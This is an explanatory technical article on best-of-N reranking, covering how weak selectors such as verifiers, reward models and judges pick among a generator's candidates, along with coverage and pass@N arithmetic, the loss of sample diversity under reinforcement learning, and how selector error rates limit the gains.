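# How much a weak selector can improve a strong generator by reranking alone

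## What is a weak selector, and what can it do by choosing?

Reranking improves a model's output without changing the model. A generator produces several candidate answers to one input, and a selector picks one to return. Engineers have used the method in speech recognition, parsing and machine translation since the 1990s, and it is now a common way to use extra computation with large language models. The selector can be a second model, a short program or a person. It is often much weaker than the generator, and the question is how much it can still improve the output. The answer matters in practice because a small selector takes little computation to run. It also matters for supervision, because people who oversee a model more capable than they are may be able to do little except choose among its outputs.

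### One input, N candidates, one choice

Language models generate text with some randomness, so asking the same model the same question N times gives N different answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-N sampling as drawing N responses independently, rating each with a scoring function, and outputting the one with the highest score. Older systems took their candidates from a search procedure that kept the n highest-scoring hypotheses instead of only the top one. Either way, the selector receives a finished list of candidates, called the n-best list, and only chooses one of them.

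A selector cannot write a new answer, combine the correct parts of different candidates, or teach the generator anything. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) expresses the resulting limit as an inequality. Let Y(c) be 1 if candidate c is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let ĉ be the candidate that the selector picks from c₁, …, c_N. For every input, Y(ĉ) ≤ max Y(cᵢ), because ĉ is one of the cᵢ. Averaged over all inputs, the left side is the system's accuracy and the right side is the oracle accuracy, the share of inputs for which at least one candidate is correct. The inequality holds however good the selector is and however similar the candidates are.

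Some related methods get past this limit by generating again. *LLM-Blender* (2023) pairs a ranker with a second model that reads the top few candidates and writes a merged answer. On about 1% of all the questions in *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model read only wrong attempts and still wrote a correct answer. Tomihari and Ichikawa feed the selector's criticisms back into generation. On a programming benchmark, picking from five candidates raised one model's score from 83.2% to 87.6%, and repairing candidates raised it to 88.9%, so most of the improvement in that case came from choosing alone.

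Selectors come in several kinds. A feature-based reranker adds up weighted features of a candidate, such as its length or the probability that the generator gave it. A trained verifier is a model trained on labelled right and wrong answers to estimate whether a candidate is correct. A reward model also turns a prompt and a response into one number, often after training on people's preferences between responses. A judge model is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade or compare the candidates. Unit tests are small programs that run candidate code and check what it does. In a software-repair system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, model-written tests cut ten candidate edits to three, and a further model-driven step picks one. A person can also choose, though *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025)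 describes human evaluation as expensive, noisy and hard to scale. Majority vote needs no second model. It returns the most common answer among the samples, which works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but fails for essays and programs, where hardly any two samples match.

### Four candidates

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four candidates for one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks the best candidate, gets 0.90, while a random pick averages about 0.74. The difference, about 0.16, is the headroom, which is the most any selector could add over a random pick from this list. The share of headroom recovered is a selector's actual gain over a random pick divided by the headroom.

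| How the selector behaves | Expected quality | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the best | 0.90 | 100% |
| Finds the best half the time, otherwise picks one of the other three at random | 0.795 | 33% |
| Gives all four the same score | 0.74 | 0% |
| Always picks the second best | 0.70 | −27% |
| Always picks the worst | 0.68 | −40% |

A selector that ties all four candidates adds nothing, because it leaves the choice to chance. If a selector gives higher scores to worse candidates, the system would do better without it. A selector that picks the second-best candidate has nearly the right order but still does worse than a random pick, because only one candidate stands out and a random pick has a one-in-four chance of landing on it.

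A judge can give many candidates the same score. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare model answers. The candidates came from two Llama models under varying instructions, so they were more mixed than one generator would produce. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty values. Two thirds of the pairs tied, and the judge recovered 21% of the possible gain over a random pick. The scoring format caused some of the loss. On 7,000 pairs, asking the same judge which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though a few hundred deliberately easy pairs inflate both recovery figures.

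It is also easy to accidentally build a selector that prefers worse answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a scoring model for image captions whose training pairs used the generator's own captions as the bad examples. The model learned to tell human writing from machine writing. On a benchmark where a machine had written both answers, it tended to score the worse answer higher, so following its scores would have been worse than choosing at random.

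### What "weak" can mean

People call a selector weak because it has fewer parameters than the generator, is worse at solving the task, or is bad at telling good candidates from bad. These traits tend to go together, but enough selectors have only one or two of them that it helps to ask which one somebody means.

A selector's parameter count can be a poor guide to how well it chooses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter selector to choose among the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The selector learned to imitate an ensemble of 33 reward and judge models with up to 72 billion parameters each, and it kept about 98% of the ensemble's accuracy. It took little compute to run, but its judgement came from models as large as the generator.

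How well a model solves problems is also a poor guide to how well it selects. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model answer 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos, eight times each, and then asked other models to pick from the eight answers. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol got 54.1% right, slightly below the generator's 55.6% for a single sample, but it reached 62.0% when picking from the list. It saw half as many video frames as the generator, which may explain why it solved no better. Its lead over the majority vote is also no longer statistically significant, after correction for multiple comparisons, if correct answers from outside the list get no credit. Phi-3.5-V, a much weaker model, went from 32.5% alone to 51.8% when picking from the list, but a random pick from the same eight answers would have done better.

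The usual explanation, that checking is easier than producing, is partly right but easy to overstate. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers very hard mathematics, models marked the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A marker that accepted every step would score exactly the share of steps that were correct, so this shows only that the models do better than accepting everything. It does not show how much they could improve a list by reranking it.

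Training can also improve a selector's ability to discriminate without changing its size. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for picking correct solutions. They gave it eight solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter model. On problems from HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, one sample from the larger model was right 40.4% of the time and the oracle reached 56.7%. The small model's selections were right 46.3% of the time before training and 56.3% after it, almost all of the possible gain, although the untrained model solved only 25% of these problems itself. The competition set is small, so the exact figure deserves little weight. On programming problems, the same trained selector raised accuracy from 55.8% to 56.3% against an oracle of 67.0%, about a twentieth of the possible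 gain. A version trained on code did barely better.

A selector can match the generator in size and solving skill and still choose badly. The clearest example is a generator that selects among its own samples. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four samples per problem from small models on three mathematics benchmarks. When each model checked its own samples, accuracy fell 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below a majority vote, though the last drop could be due to chance. With the same candidates, prompt and decision rule, a 117-billion-parameter checker from another model family gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. Across 21 models, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that better solvers are generally more accurate checkers, but more often accept wrong answers written by themselves or by closely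 related models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that how often a checker recognises a correct answer depends on the difficulty of the problem, while how easy a generator's errors are to detect depends on the generator's ability.

Discrimination therefore depends on the selector, the generator and the task. A selector is usually called weak if it is smaller than the generator or worse at solving the problem. Neither fact is enough to predict how well it will choose, so this has to be measured on the actual candidates.

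### A gain over what?

Reported gains also depend on the baseline, which is the output the system would return without the selector. One random sample is the easiest baseline to beat. Models often answer better with *greedy decoding*, which takes the most likely next word at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) reports that random samples score well below greedy output on several datasets, with the largest gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A selector's first few points of gain over a random sample can therefore just bring it closer to what greedy decoding would have scored without a selector.

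Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four benchmarks. On average, the first sample was right 68.4% of the time, the majority vote 72.2%, and the pick of a reward model that topped a public leaderboard 72.7%. The oracle reached 91.9%. The reward model gained 4.3 points over the first sample and recovered 18% of the headroom, which alone would probably persuade a reader to use it. But it gained half a point over the majority vote, which needs only the samples, and recovered under 3% of the headroom measured from there.

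When the baseline is strong, a selector can also make results worse. If the generator's own first choice in the four-candidate list is the 0.90 answer, the headroom over that baseline is zero and any change lowers the score. Agrawal and colleagues compare selection with a majority vote by counting two kinds of change. The selector can repair cases where the vote is wrong and a correct candidate exists, and it can spoil cases where the vote is right but the samples disagree. Of their 1,170 GSM8K cases, 71 could be repaired. The models checking their own work repaired 18 and spoiled 57, while the large outside checker, allowed to reason freely, repaired 67 and spoiled one. Even a strong selector may not help when the vote is already very good. On a video benchmark in *Selecting or Solving?* where the vote was right about 91% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol and another frontier model both scored below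 the vote.

### The list and the selector's information

Every selector is limited by which answers are in the list and by how well it can tell them apart. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates these limits by keeping one set of samples fixed and changing only the selector. The samples were 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, from a model of about a billion parameters. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect grader reached 77.2%, the highest score possible, because only that share of questions had a correct answer among the 32.

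Flipping a tenth of the perfect grader's verdicts at random lowered the score to 53.1%. Flipping three tenths lowered it to 28.7%, still better than one sample but far below the 45.5% that a majority vote achieved on the same answers. The last selector checked only whether an answer followed the required format. It made no random errors, but format had very little to do with correctness, so it scored 21.3% even though the list contained right answers for more than three quarters of the questions.

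## How good is the best candidate on offer?

Oracle accuracy, also called coverage or pass@N, depends on how often the generator is right, how its correct answers are spread across the questions, and how much its samples differ. It is easy to compute, but it usually overstates what a selector can achieve.

### From one question to many

Suppose each sample for one question is right with probability p, independently of the others. All N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.27 and ten samples, that is 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%.

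Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates from the model's solve rates on 128 individual problems that ten samples include a correct answer for only 61% of them. The model almost never solves 44 of the problems, so ten samples cannot solve much more than the other 84, which are 66% of the set.

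Coverage on a benchmark should be calculated by computing 1 − (1 − p)^N for each question and then taking the average. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high a figure when some questions are harder than others. For example, if a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, its average accuracy is 50%. The formula then gives 99.9% for ten samples, but the true coverage is 50% for any number of samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that unequal difficulty always lowers coverage in this way. Samples can be independent on each question and still fail together across the benchmark, because one failure is evidence that the question is hard and that the next sample will fail too.

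Researchers usually estimate coverage by drawing more samples than they need. If C of N samples are correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains no correct sample is the number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong samples, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. One minus this ratio is the estimate of pass@k for that question. For example, if two of 16 samples are correct, a random subset of four contains a correct one 45% of the time. The estimate averages over all subsets of size k, so it does not depend on the order of the samples.

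### Why coverage keeps growing slowly

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Coverage rose over the whole range for almost every model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH problems rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, and Gemma-2B's coverage of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. In many cases the curve followed an exponentiated power law, coverage ≈ exp(−aN^(−b)), where N is the number of samples and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and task. When coverage is already high, the share of unsolved problems therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−b).

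A power law falls much more slowly than the chance of missing a single question, which falls exponentially with the number of samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that both can hold if enough questions have a tiny p, the chance that one sample solves the question. After N samples, the model has probably solved most questions with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/N. If the density of questions near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law if and only if the density has this kind of tail.

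If a benchmark's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is 1/(N + 1), so b = 1 and doubling the samples roughly halves the misses. Real benchmarks often have more very hard questions than this, which lowers b. With b = 0.3, halving the misses takes about ten times as many samples.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the individual curves. On each of 128 MATH problems, the Pythia models' failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, although the average across problems followed a power law. They found the same pattern in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker repeatedly tries to get a model to answer a harmful request. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. This fits the explanation, because the attackers eventually succeeded on every prompt, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts.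 *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar curve either from a mix of easy and hard problems or from correlation between attempts. Since either could produce a good fit to the average, the curves for individual problems are better evidence.

Some questions may have p = 0, and drawing more samples does not help with those. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. But a run of failures does not prove that p = 0. If p is 1 in 2,048, then 2,048 samples contain no success about 37% of the time. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) draws 2,048 answers per mathematics problem and still warns that when none is correct, correct answers may only be rare.

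Extrapolating the curve is risky for the same reason. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per question do not determine coverage beyond n samples, even with unlimited questions, without an assumption about the distribution of difficulty. Iyengar tested several such assumptions by treating 175 software-repair systems as 175 attempts at the same 500 issues. In predictions from a few systems to the rest, a fitted power law was off by 1.9 percentage points on average, and a standard smooth distribution of difficulty was off by 3.8 because it allowed for too few issues that no system solves.

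### What newer generators leave in the list

Many correct answers from newer models still go unused. On the video questions described earlier, *Selecting or Solving?* reports that the oracle rose from 78.8% with eight samples to 82.5% with sixteen, while the majority vote stayed at about 59%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, coverage rose from 12.0% with one sample to 33.2% with 16 and 76.7% with 1,024.

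The room for improvement is smaller in other tasks. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies models that read a screenshot and output the location to click. The best of eight samples was 5.1 to 11.0 points more accurate than greedy decoding, depending on the model. A simple selector that chose the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

A selector can only affect correctness when a list contains both right and wrong candidates. In ScaleDiag's data, 23.1% of lists were mixed in this way, ranging from 9.2% for one model to 32.6% for another. If each of N independent samples has probability p of being correct, the chance of a mixed list is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With eight samples, it is 99% at p = 0.5 and 15% at p = 0.02. When the greedy answer was wrong but the oracle's was right, the correct point often appeared only once or twice among the eight samples, which is also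 why picking the most central point helped so little.

### When the oracle counts luck

On a multiple-choice test, guessing can put a correct answer in the list, and it counts towards oracle accuracy all the same. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, in *Weaver*, report results for two Llama models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They drew 100 answers per question:

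| Generator | Majority vote | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 95.2% | 64.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | 82.8% | 37.3 points |

The weaker model has the higher oracle score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take the larger model's 82.8% as a sign of how hard the questions are, but difficulty can't fully explain it, because random guessing among four options would include the right letter 94% of the time in ten attempts and practically always in 100. The larger model scores below random guessing because it repeats its answers, and on about 17% of the questions it never gave the right letter in 100 attempts. The smaller model is less consistent, so it lands on the right letter more often without knowing the answer. Anyone who chose a generator by its headroom would choose the smaller model, and would then need a selector that can answer graduate-level science questions.

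This reversal depends on the test. On MMLU Pro, which usually offers more options, the larger model has the higher oracle accuracy, 92.0% against 89.0%. On MATH500, where the model has to write out an answer, both models reach about 99%.

Free-form answers can also be guessed if the same few answers keep coming up. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) compared sampling from a model with guessing the most common answers in the MATH training set, using the same guesses for every problem. The guesses covered more problems than samples from any of the Pythia models. For the much stronger Llama-3-70B, 1,000 samples covered 97% of problems and 1,000 guesses covered 73%. Ten samples followed by 990 guesses covered 91%, so most of the model's gain over guessing came from its first ten samples.

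Yona and colleagues suggest correcting coverage for guessing by subtracting the guessers' coverage from the model's, then dividing by one minus the guessers' coverage. For Llama-3-70B that is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89%. The comparison somewhat favors guessing, since the fixed list never repeats an answer and a model often does. On GPQA with 100 tries, the correction leaves nothing to measure, because blind guessing already covers every question.

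Luck probably explains most of the coverage of very weak models, but much less of the coverage of capable ones. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the correct answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. Brown and colleagues had checked 105 correct Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions to easier problems and found more than 90% valid. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined 25 grade-school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one of the model's correct answers had valid reasoning behind it. Programs that must pass many tests are also very hard to get right by accident.

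If only the final answer counts, a lucky guess that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is scored as correct. But a selector that reads the reasoning will find the errors and have good reason to reject the answer. To choose it, the selector would have to get lucky too, or know the answer from elsewhere. If it knows the answer, it is solving the problem itself and hardly needs the list.

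Even a genuinely correct answer may be too rare for a selector to find. A question that the model first solves after about a thousand samples typically has one correct candidate and hundreds of wrong ones. Increasing the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage by more than 15 points. The majority vote and reward models that Brown and colleagues tried captured almost none of that gain, and the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

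The oracle also depends on the answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% on the GSM8K sample used by Brown and colleagues, because the recorded answer to one problem was wrong.

### The worst candidate

A longer list is also more likely to contain a wrong candidate that the selector could pick. If each candidate is right with probability p, a list of N contains at least one error with probability 1 − p^N, which rises with N as coverage does. When a generator is right 90% of the time on a question, a list of ten contains an error 65% of the time. Without a selector, the user would see an error only 10% of the time.

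Yang, Zhang and Dong (2017), in *Neural Reranking for Named Entity Recognition*, measured the best and worst scores that reranking could produce. Their systems marked the names of people, places and organisations in news text and were scored by F1, which combines the share of real names found with the share of marks that were right. Their simpler baseline scored 88.15. Always choosing the best of its ten candidates would have raised the score to 97.13, a gain of about nine points, while always choosing the worst would have lowered it to 39.08, a loss of about 49. With longer lists, the best score rose and the worst fell.

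The trained reranker reached 89.25, gaining 12% of the available headroom. It combined its own score with the baseline's probability for each candidate. This probably helped it avoid the worst candidates, since a search procedure ranks its candidates and the low-ranked ones are often bad. Independent samples from a language model have no such ranking, although a selector can still use each sample's probability.

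The gap in quality between the best and worst candidates doesn't measure how hard they are to tell apart. Yang and colleagues found that selection became less accurate as sentences grew longer. Their explanation is that two labellings of a long sentence can agree almost everywhere, so most of the reranker's input is the same for both.

### How to get candidates that differ

Near-duplicate candidates lengthen the list without making it more likely to contain a correct answer. If ten candidates are really two answers with small changes in wording, the list has only two chances to include a correct one. If each distinct answer is correct with probability p = 0.27, coverage is 47%, compared with 96% for ten independent attempts.

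Candidates are most alike when they come from a search procedure. Beam search builds an output word by word and keeps the few highest-scoring partial outputs at each step. The final outputs often share a long beginning and differ only in a comma or a synonym. *Diverse beam search* divides the beam into groups, fills them one after another, and lowers a group's score for choosing a word that earlier groups chose at the same position. A larger penalty makes the outputs more varied but less probable. Because the penalty applies only to words, two translations can use different words and still contain the same mistake.

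Independent sampling also produces repeats, but the coverage formula still holds. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten has a low p on that question. Changing p requires changing the distribution that the samples come from.

The usual way to control how much the candidates vary is *temperature*. A model gives a score z to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of choosing a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one token has a probability of 90% and the only other token has 10% at T = 1, the split becomes 75% to 25% at T = 2 and about 99% to 1% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability.

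A higher temperature gives less likely answers more weight, which can help when the model's most likely answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. It also makes errors more common, and these add up over a long answer. If a higher temperature adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, only 37% of 1,000-token solutions avoid one. The best temperature therefore rises with the number of samples, up to a point. With one sample there is no reason to take the extra risk, but with a hundred, many can be bad as long as the selector can recognise them.

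### Training that narrows the list

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. The model writes several solutions, the program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This raises accuracy on a single sample, but researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether it also reduces coverage.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one or a few samples, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each model had 128 samples per problem. They conclude that the training makes a model better at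 reaching some solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose others.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests how training can shrink the range of problems a model can solve given many tries. A common training method draws a small group of solutions per problem and rewards each one relative to the rest of the group. If all of them fail, the problem contributes little or no training signal. For a problem with p = 0.01, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time. Training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's most likely approaches even more likely, so a rare correct approach can disappear before training has ever rewarded it. On this account, the damage falls on problems that the model solves less than one time in ten but would probably solve within a few hundred tries, which are the ones where a long list of candidates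 is useful.

Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B that kept the model close to its original behaviour on any problem where eight samples from the original model all failed. Over three training runs, this improved both single-sample accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary training. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, find that training on small groups of samples can also drive out approaches that are as correct as those that survive. Their method stores varied solutions from the original model and trains on them again when they start to disappear. Both remedies work, which is decent evidence that the loss comes from the way samples are drawn during training and that developers can avoid some of it.

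*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) points out that a trained model can lose a solution either by never starting on the approach or by starting and failing to carry it through. Counting the different final answers cannot distinguish between the two.

Cheng and colleagues report the most detailed recent figures. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and drew 1,024 answers per test problem before and after training. Each cell gives coverage before → after training, in per cent.

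| Benchmark | 1 sample | 16 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 67.2 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 33.2 → 51.2 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 42.7 → 46.3 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 91.1 → 84.5 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 17.9 → 28.7 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

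With 1,024 samples, coverage fell on three benchmarks and rose on three. The fall on AIME 2024 and the rise on AIME 2025 are tiny, at two problems out of 30 each. The fall on GPQA may not be a real loss, because a model that guesses less will pick the right letter by luck less often, as with the two Llama models. Coverage rose a lot on BoxNet, where the base model was very weak. A second model, Gemma-3-12B, also improved on BoxNet, from 16% to 30%, but lost a little on all the mathematics sets.

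Cheng and colleagues explain how training can raise or lower coverage without the model learning anything new. In their mathematical model, each solution starts with a choice of strategy, and training shifts weight towards the strategies that worked on the training problems. Coverage falls on test problems that need a strategy that lost weight, and rises on those that need a rare strategy that gained weight. Fine-tuning on worked examples narrows the range of strategies more, because it keeps only those that the examples support. In 16 solutions per question, they counted an average of 3.24 different strategies before reinforcement learning and 2.66 after it. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. Those strategies could be new, or just too rare to show up in 16 samples.

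Other results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3 model of the same size raised single-sample accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered coverage at 64 samples from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that three trained models stayed clearly ahead of their base versions up to 16 samples. This does not test the claim by Yue and colleagues, who also expect trained models to lead at so few samples. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training broadened coverage.

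The dispute matters less for reranking because few systems draw a thousand samples per question. With 16 samples, the trained Qwen model produced a correct answer at least once more often than the untrained model on every benchmark in the table except the multiple-choice one. Training also left less room for a selector to improve the results. On MATH500, the gap between one sample and the best of 16 shrank from 18 points to 6 because training had made correct answers common. A selector can look less useful after such training even though the whole system is better.

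It is unclear how much of the lost variety a higher temperature could restore. Cheng and colleagues sampled from both versions at the same temperature, and a trained model usually puts more probability on its top choices at any given temperature. Zhou expects that raising the temperature won't help once training has pushed the probability of a correct approach close to zero, but presents this as an untested prediction.

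### Mixing generators

Another way to get different candidates is to take them from different models. Suppose model A solves one question with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, and model B has these probabilities reversed. Ten samples from A cover 83% of the questions on average, while five samples from each model cover 98%. The mixture would have no advantage if B had the same solve rates as A on both questions.

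Real models are closer to having the same strengths. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, a model from a different company, on the 128 MATH problems. Their solve rates correlated at 0.80, and on 38 of the problems each model was right less than 5% of the time. Mixing them added 1.6 points of coverage, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Across the pairs of models that Iyengar studied in mathematics and programming, the estimated correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.96.

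Adding more models does not necessarily produce an acceptable candidate. Of the 500 software issues that the 175 repair systems attempted, 26 were solved by none of the systems and another 41 by fewer than 5% of them. Some of these issues may have faulty tests or descriptions, but whatever the reason, a selector cannot pick an acceptable candidate if the list has none.

Iyengar also gives the exact condition for a second generator to help when the selector is perfect. Each question is weighted by (1 − p_A)^N, the chance that N samples from model A all fail. Replacing some of A's samples with samples from model B raises coverage only if the weighted average of log(1 − p_B) is below that of log(1 − p_A). This means B has to be better on the questions that A still gets wrong after N tries. B's average accuracy hardly matters, so it can help even if it is worse overall, and it can be useless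 despite a better average if its gains are on questions that A already solves.

A real selector also has to deal with the wrong candidates that B adds. If eight samples come from a model that is right half the time on some question, adding eight from a model that is right 5% of the time raises the chance that the list contains a correct answer only from 99.6% to 99.7%. The expected share of correct candidates drops from 50% to 27.5%, so a random pick does much worse, and a selector with little skill may do worse too. If the first model is right only 1% of the time, the same eight additions raise coverage from 8% to 39%, which is worth the extra wrong answers. Raising the temperature involves the same trade-off, since it also adds variety but makes the candidates worse.

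Spreading samples over every available model is a poor default. Iyengar compared several ways of splitting a fixed budget among generators, using a simulated selector that sometimes made mistakes. An even split scored 16.7 points below the best split on MATH and 3.6 points below it on programming problems. Part of the loss arose because one sample from the largest model used as much of the budget as several from the small ones. Using a small set of labelled problems to choose the split came within a point of the best result on both.

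## How much of the headroom can an imperfect selector recover?

Even if the list contains a correct answer, the selector has to find it among the wrong ones. How often it succeeds depends on its error rates and on how its errors change as the list grows. The arithmetic is simplest when every answer is either right or wrong.

### Right-or-wrong answers

Suppose a selector accepts or rejects each candidate separately, as a set of unit tests does. The system returns one accepted candidate at random, or nothing if the selector rejects them all. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct. The selector accepts a correct candidate with probability τ, its true positive rate, and an incorrect one with probability f, its false positive rate.

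A candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = τp. Wrong candidates get through with probability f(1 − p), so the total chance of acceptance is s = a + f(1 − p). The selector accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted candidate is right with probability a/s. The chance of returning a right answer is the product:

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula for candidates that are independent given the question, with the same error rates for each, and counts an empty return as a failure.

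If p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.27, s = 0.41, and the precision ceiling a/s is about 66%. With ten candidates, coverage is 97%, but the system returns a right answer only 66% of the time, so the selector recovers about half of the headroom over a random sample. More samples hardly help, because the selector already accepts at least one candidate in more than 99% of lists.

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before selection, the odds that a candidate is right are p/(1 − p), and acceptance by the selector multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, τ/f. In the example, 0.3/0.7 times 4.5 gives odds of 1.93, or a probability of 66%, as before. Halving the false positive rate to 0.1 would raise the ceiling to 79%, while accepting every right candidate would raise it only to 68%. On a question that the generator solves once in a hundred tries, the original selector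 has a ceiling of 4%. Even if the generator drew a thousand samples, which would almost certainly include a right answer, the selector would almost certainly return a wrong one.

### Strict and lenient selectors

A selector that rejects many correct candidates can still do very well if it rarely accepts wrong ones. The table compares the selector above with a stricter one that accepts only 70% of correct candidates but no wrong ones, again with p = 0.3.

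| Samples | Coverage | Lenient selector (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2) | Strict selector (τ = 0.7, f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% | 100% |

With one sample, both selectors do worse than no selector, because they sometimes reject the only right answer. Iyengar found this on real software issues, where filtering a repair system's single attempt through a model-based checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. With more attempts, rejecting a right answer does less harm, since another may follow. A proof checker is close to the ideal strict selector because it doesn't accept invalid proofs, though it may fail to verify a valid one.

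*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that keeps sampling until the selector accepts something, which takes 1/s tries on average. The system's shortfall depends on Youden's index J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With no limit on sampling, the result implies that the selector recovers a share pJ/s of the headroom. Both selectors in the table have J = 0.7, but the lenient one recovers 51% of the headroom in an average of 2.4 tries, while the strict one recovers all of it in 4.8. Which selector is better therefore depends on how many samples the system can draw, so a single number for accuracy is not enough to choose between them.

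The lenient selector is ahead at two samples but far behind at ten, so a trial with few samples would favor the wrong selector for use with many. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy with little computation does not usually determine accuracy with a lot of it. It also shows that sampling until acceptance is more accurate than best-of-N for the same amount of computation, although both reach the same accuracy as computation grows without limit.

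If false positives are very rare, the ceiling may not matter at practical sample sizes. Iyengar compares a real selector with one that has the same true positive rate but never accepts a wrong answer, and proves that their success rates differ by at most N·f(1 − p). With f = 0.001 and ten samples, that is less than one percentage point.

### Can a weak generator catch up by sampling more?

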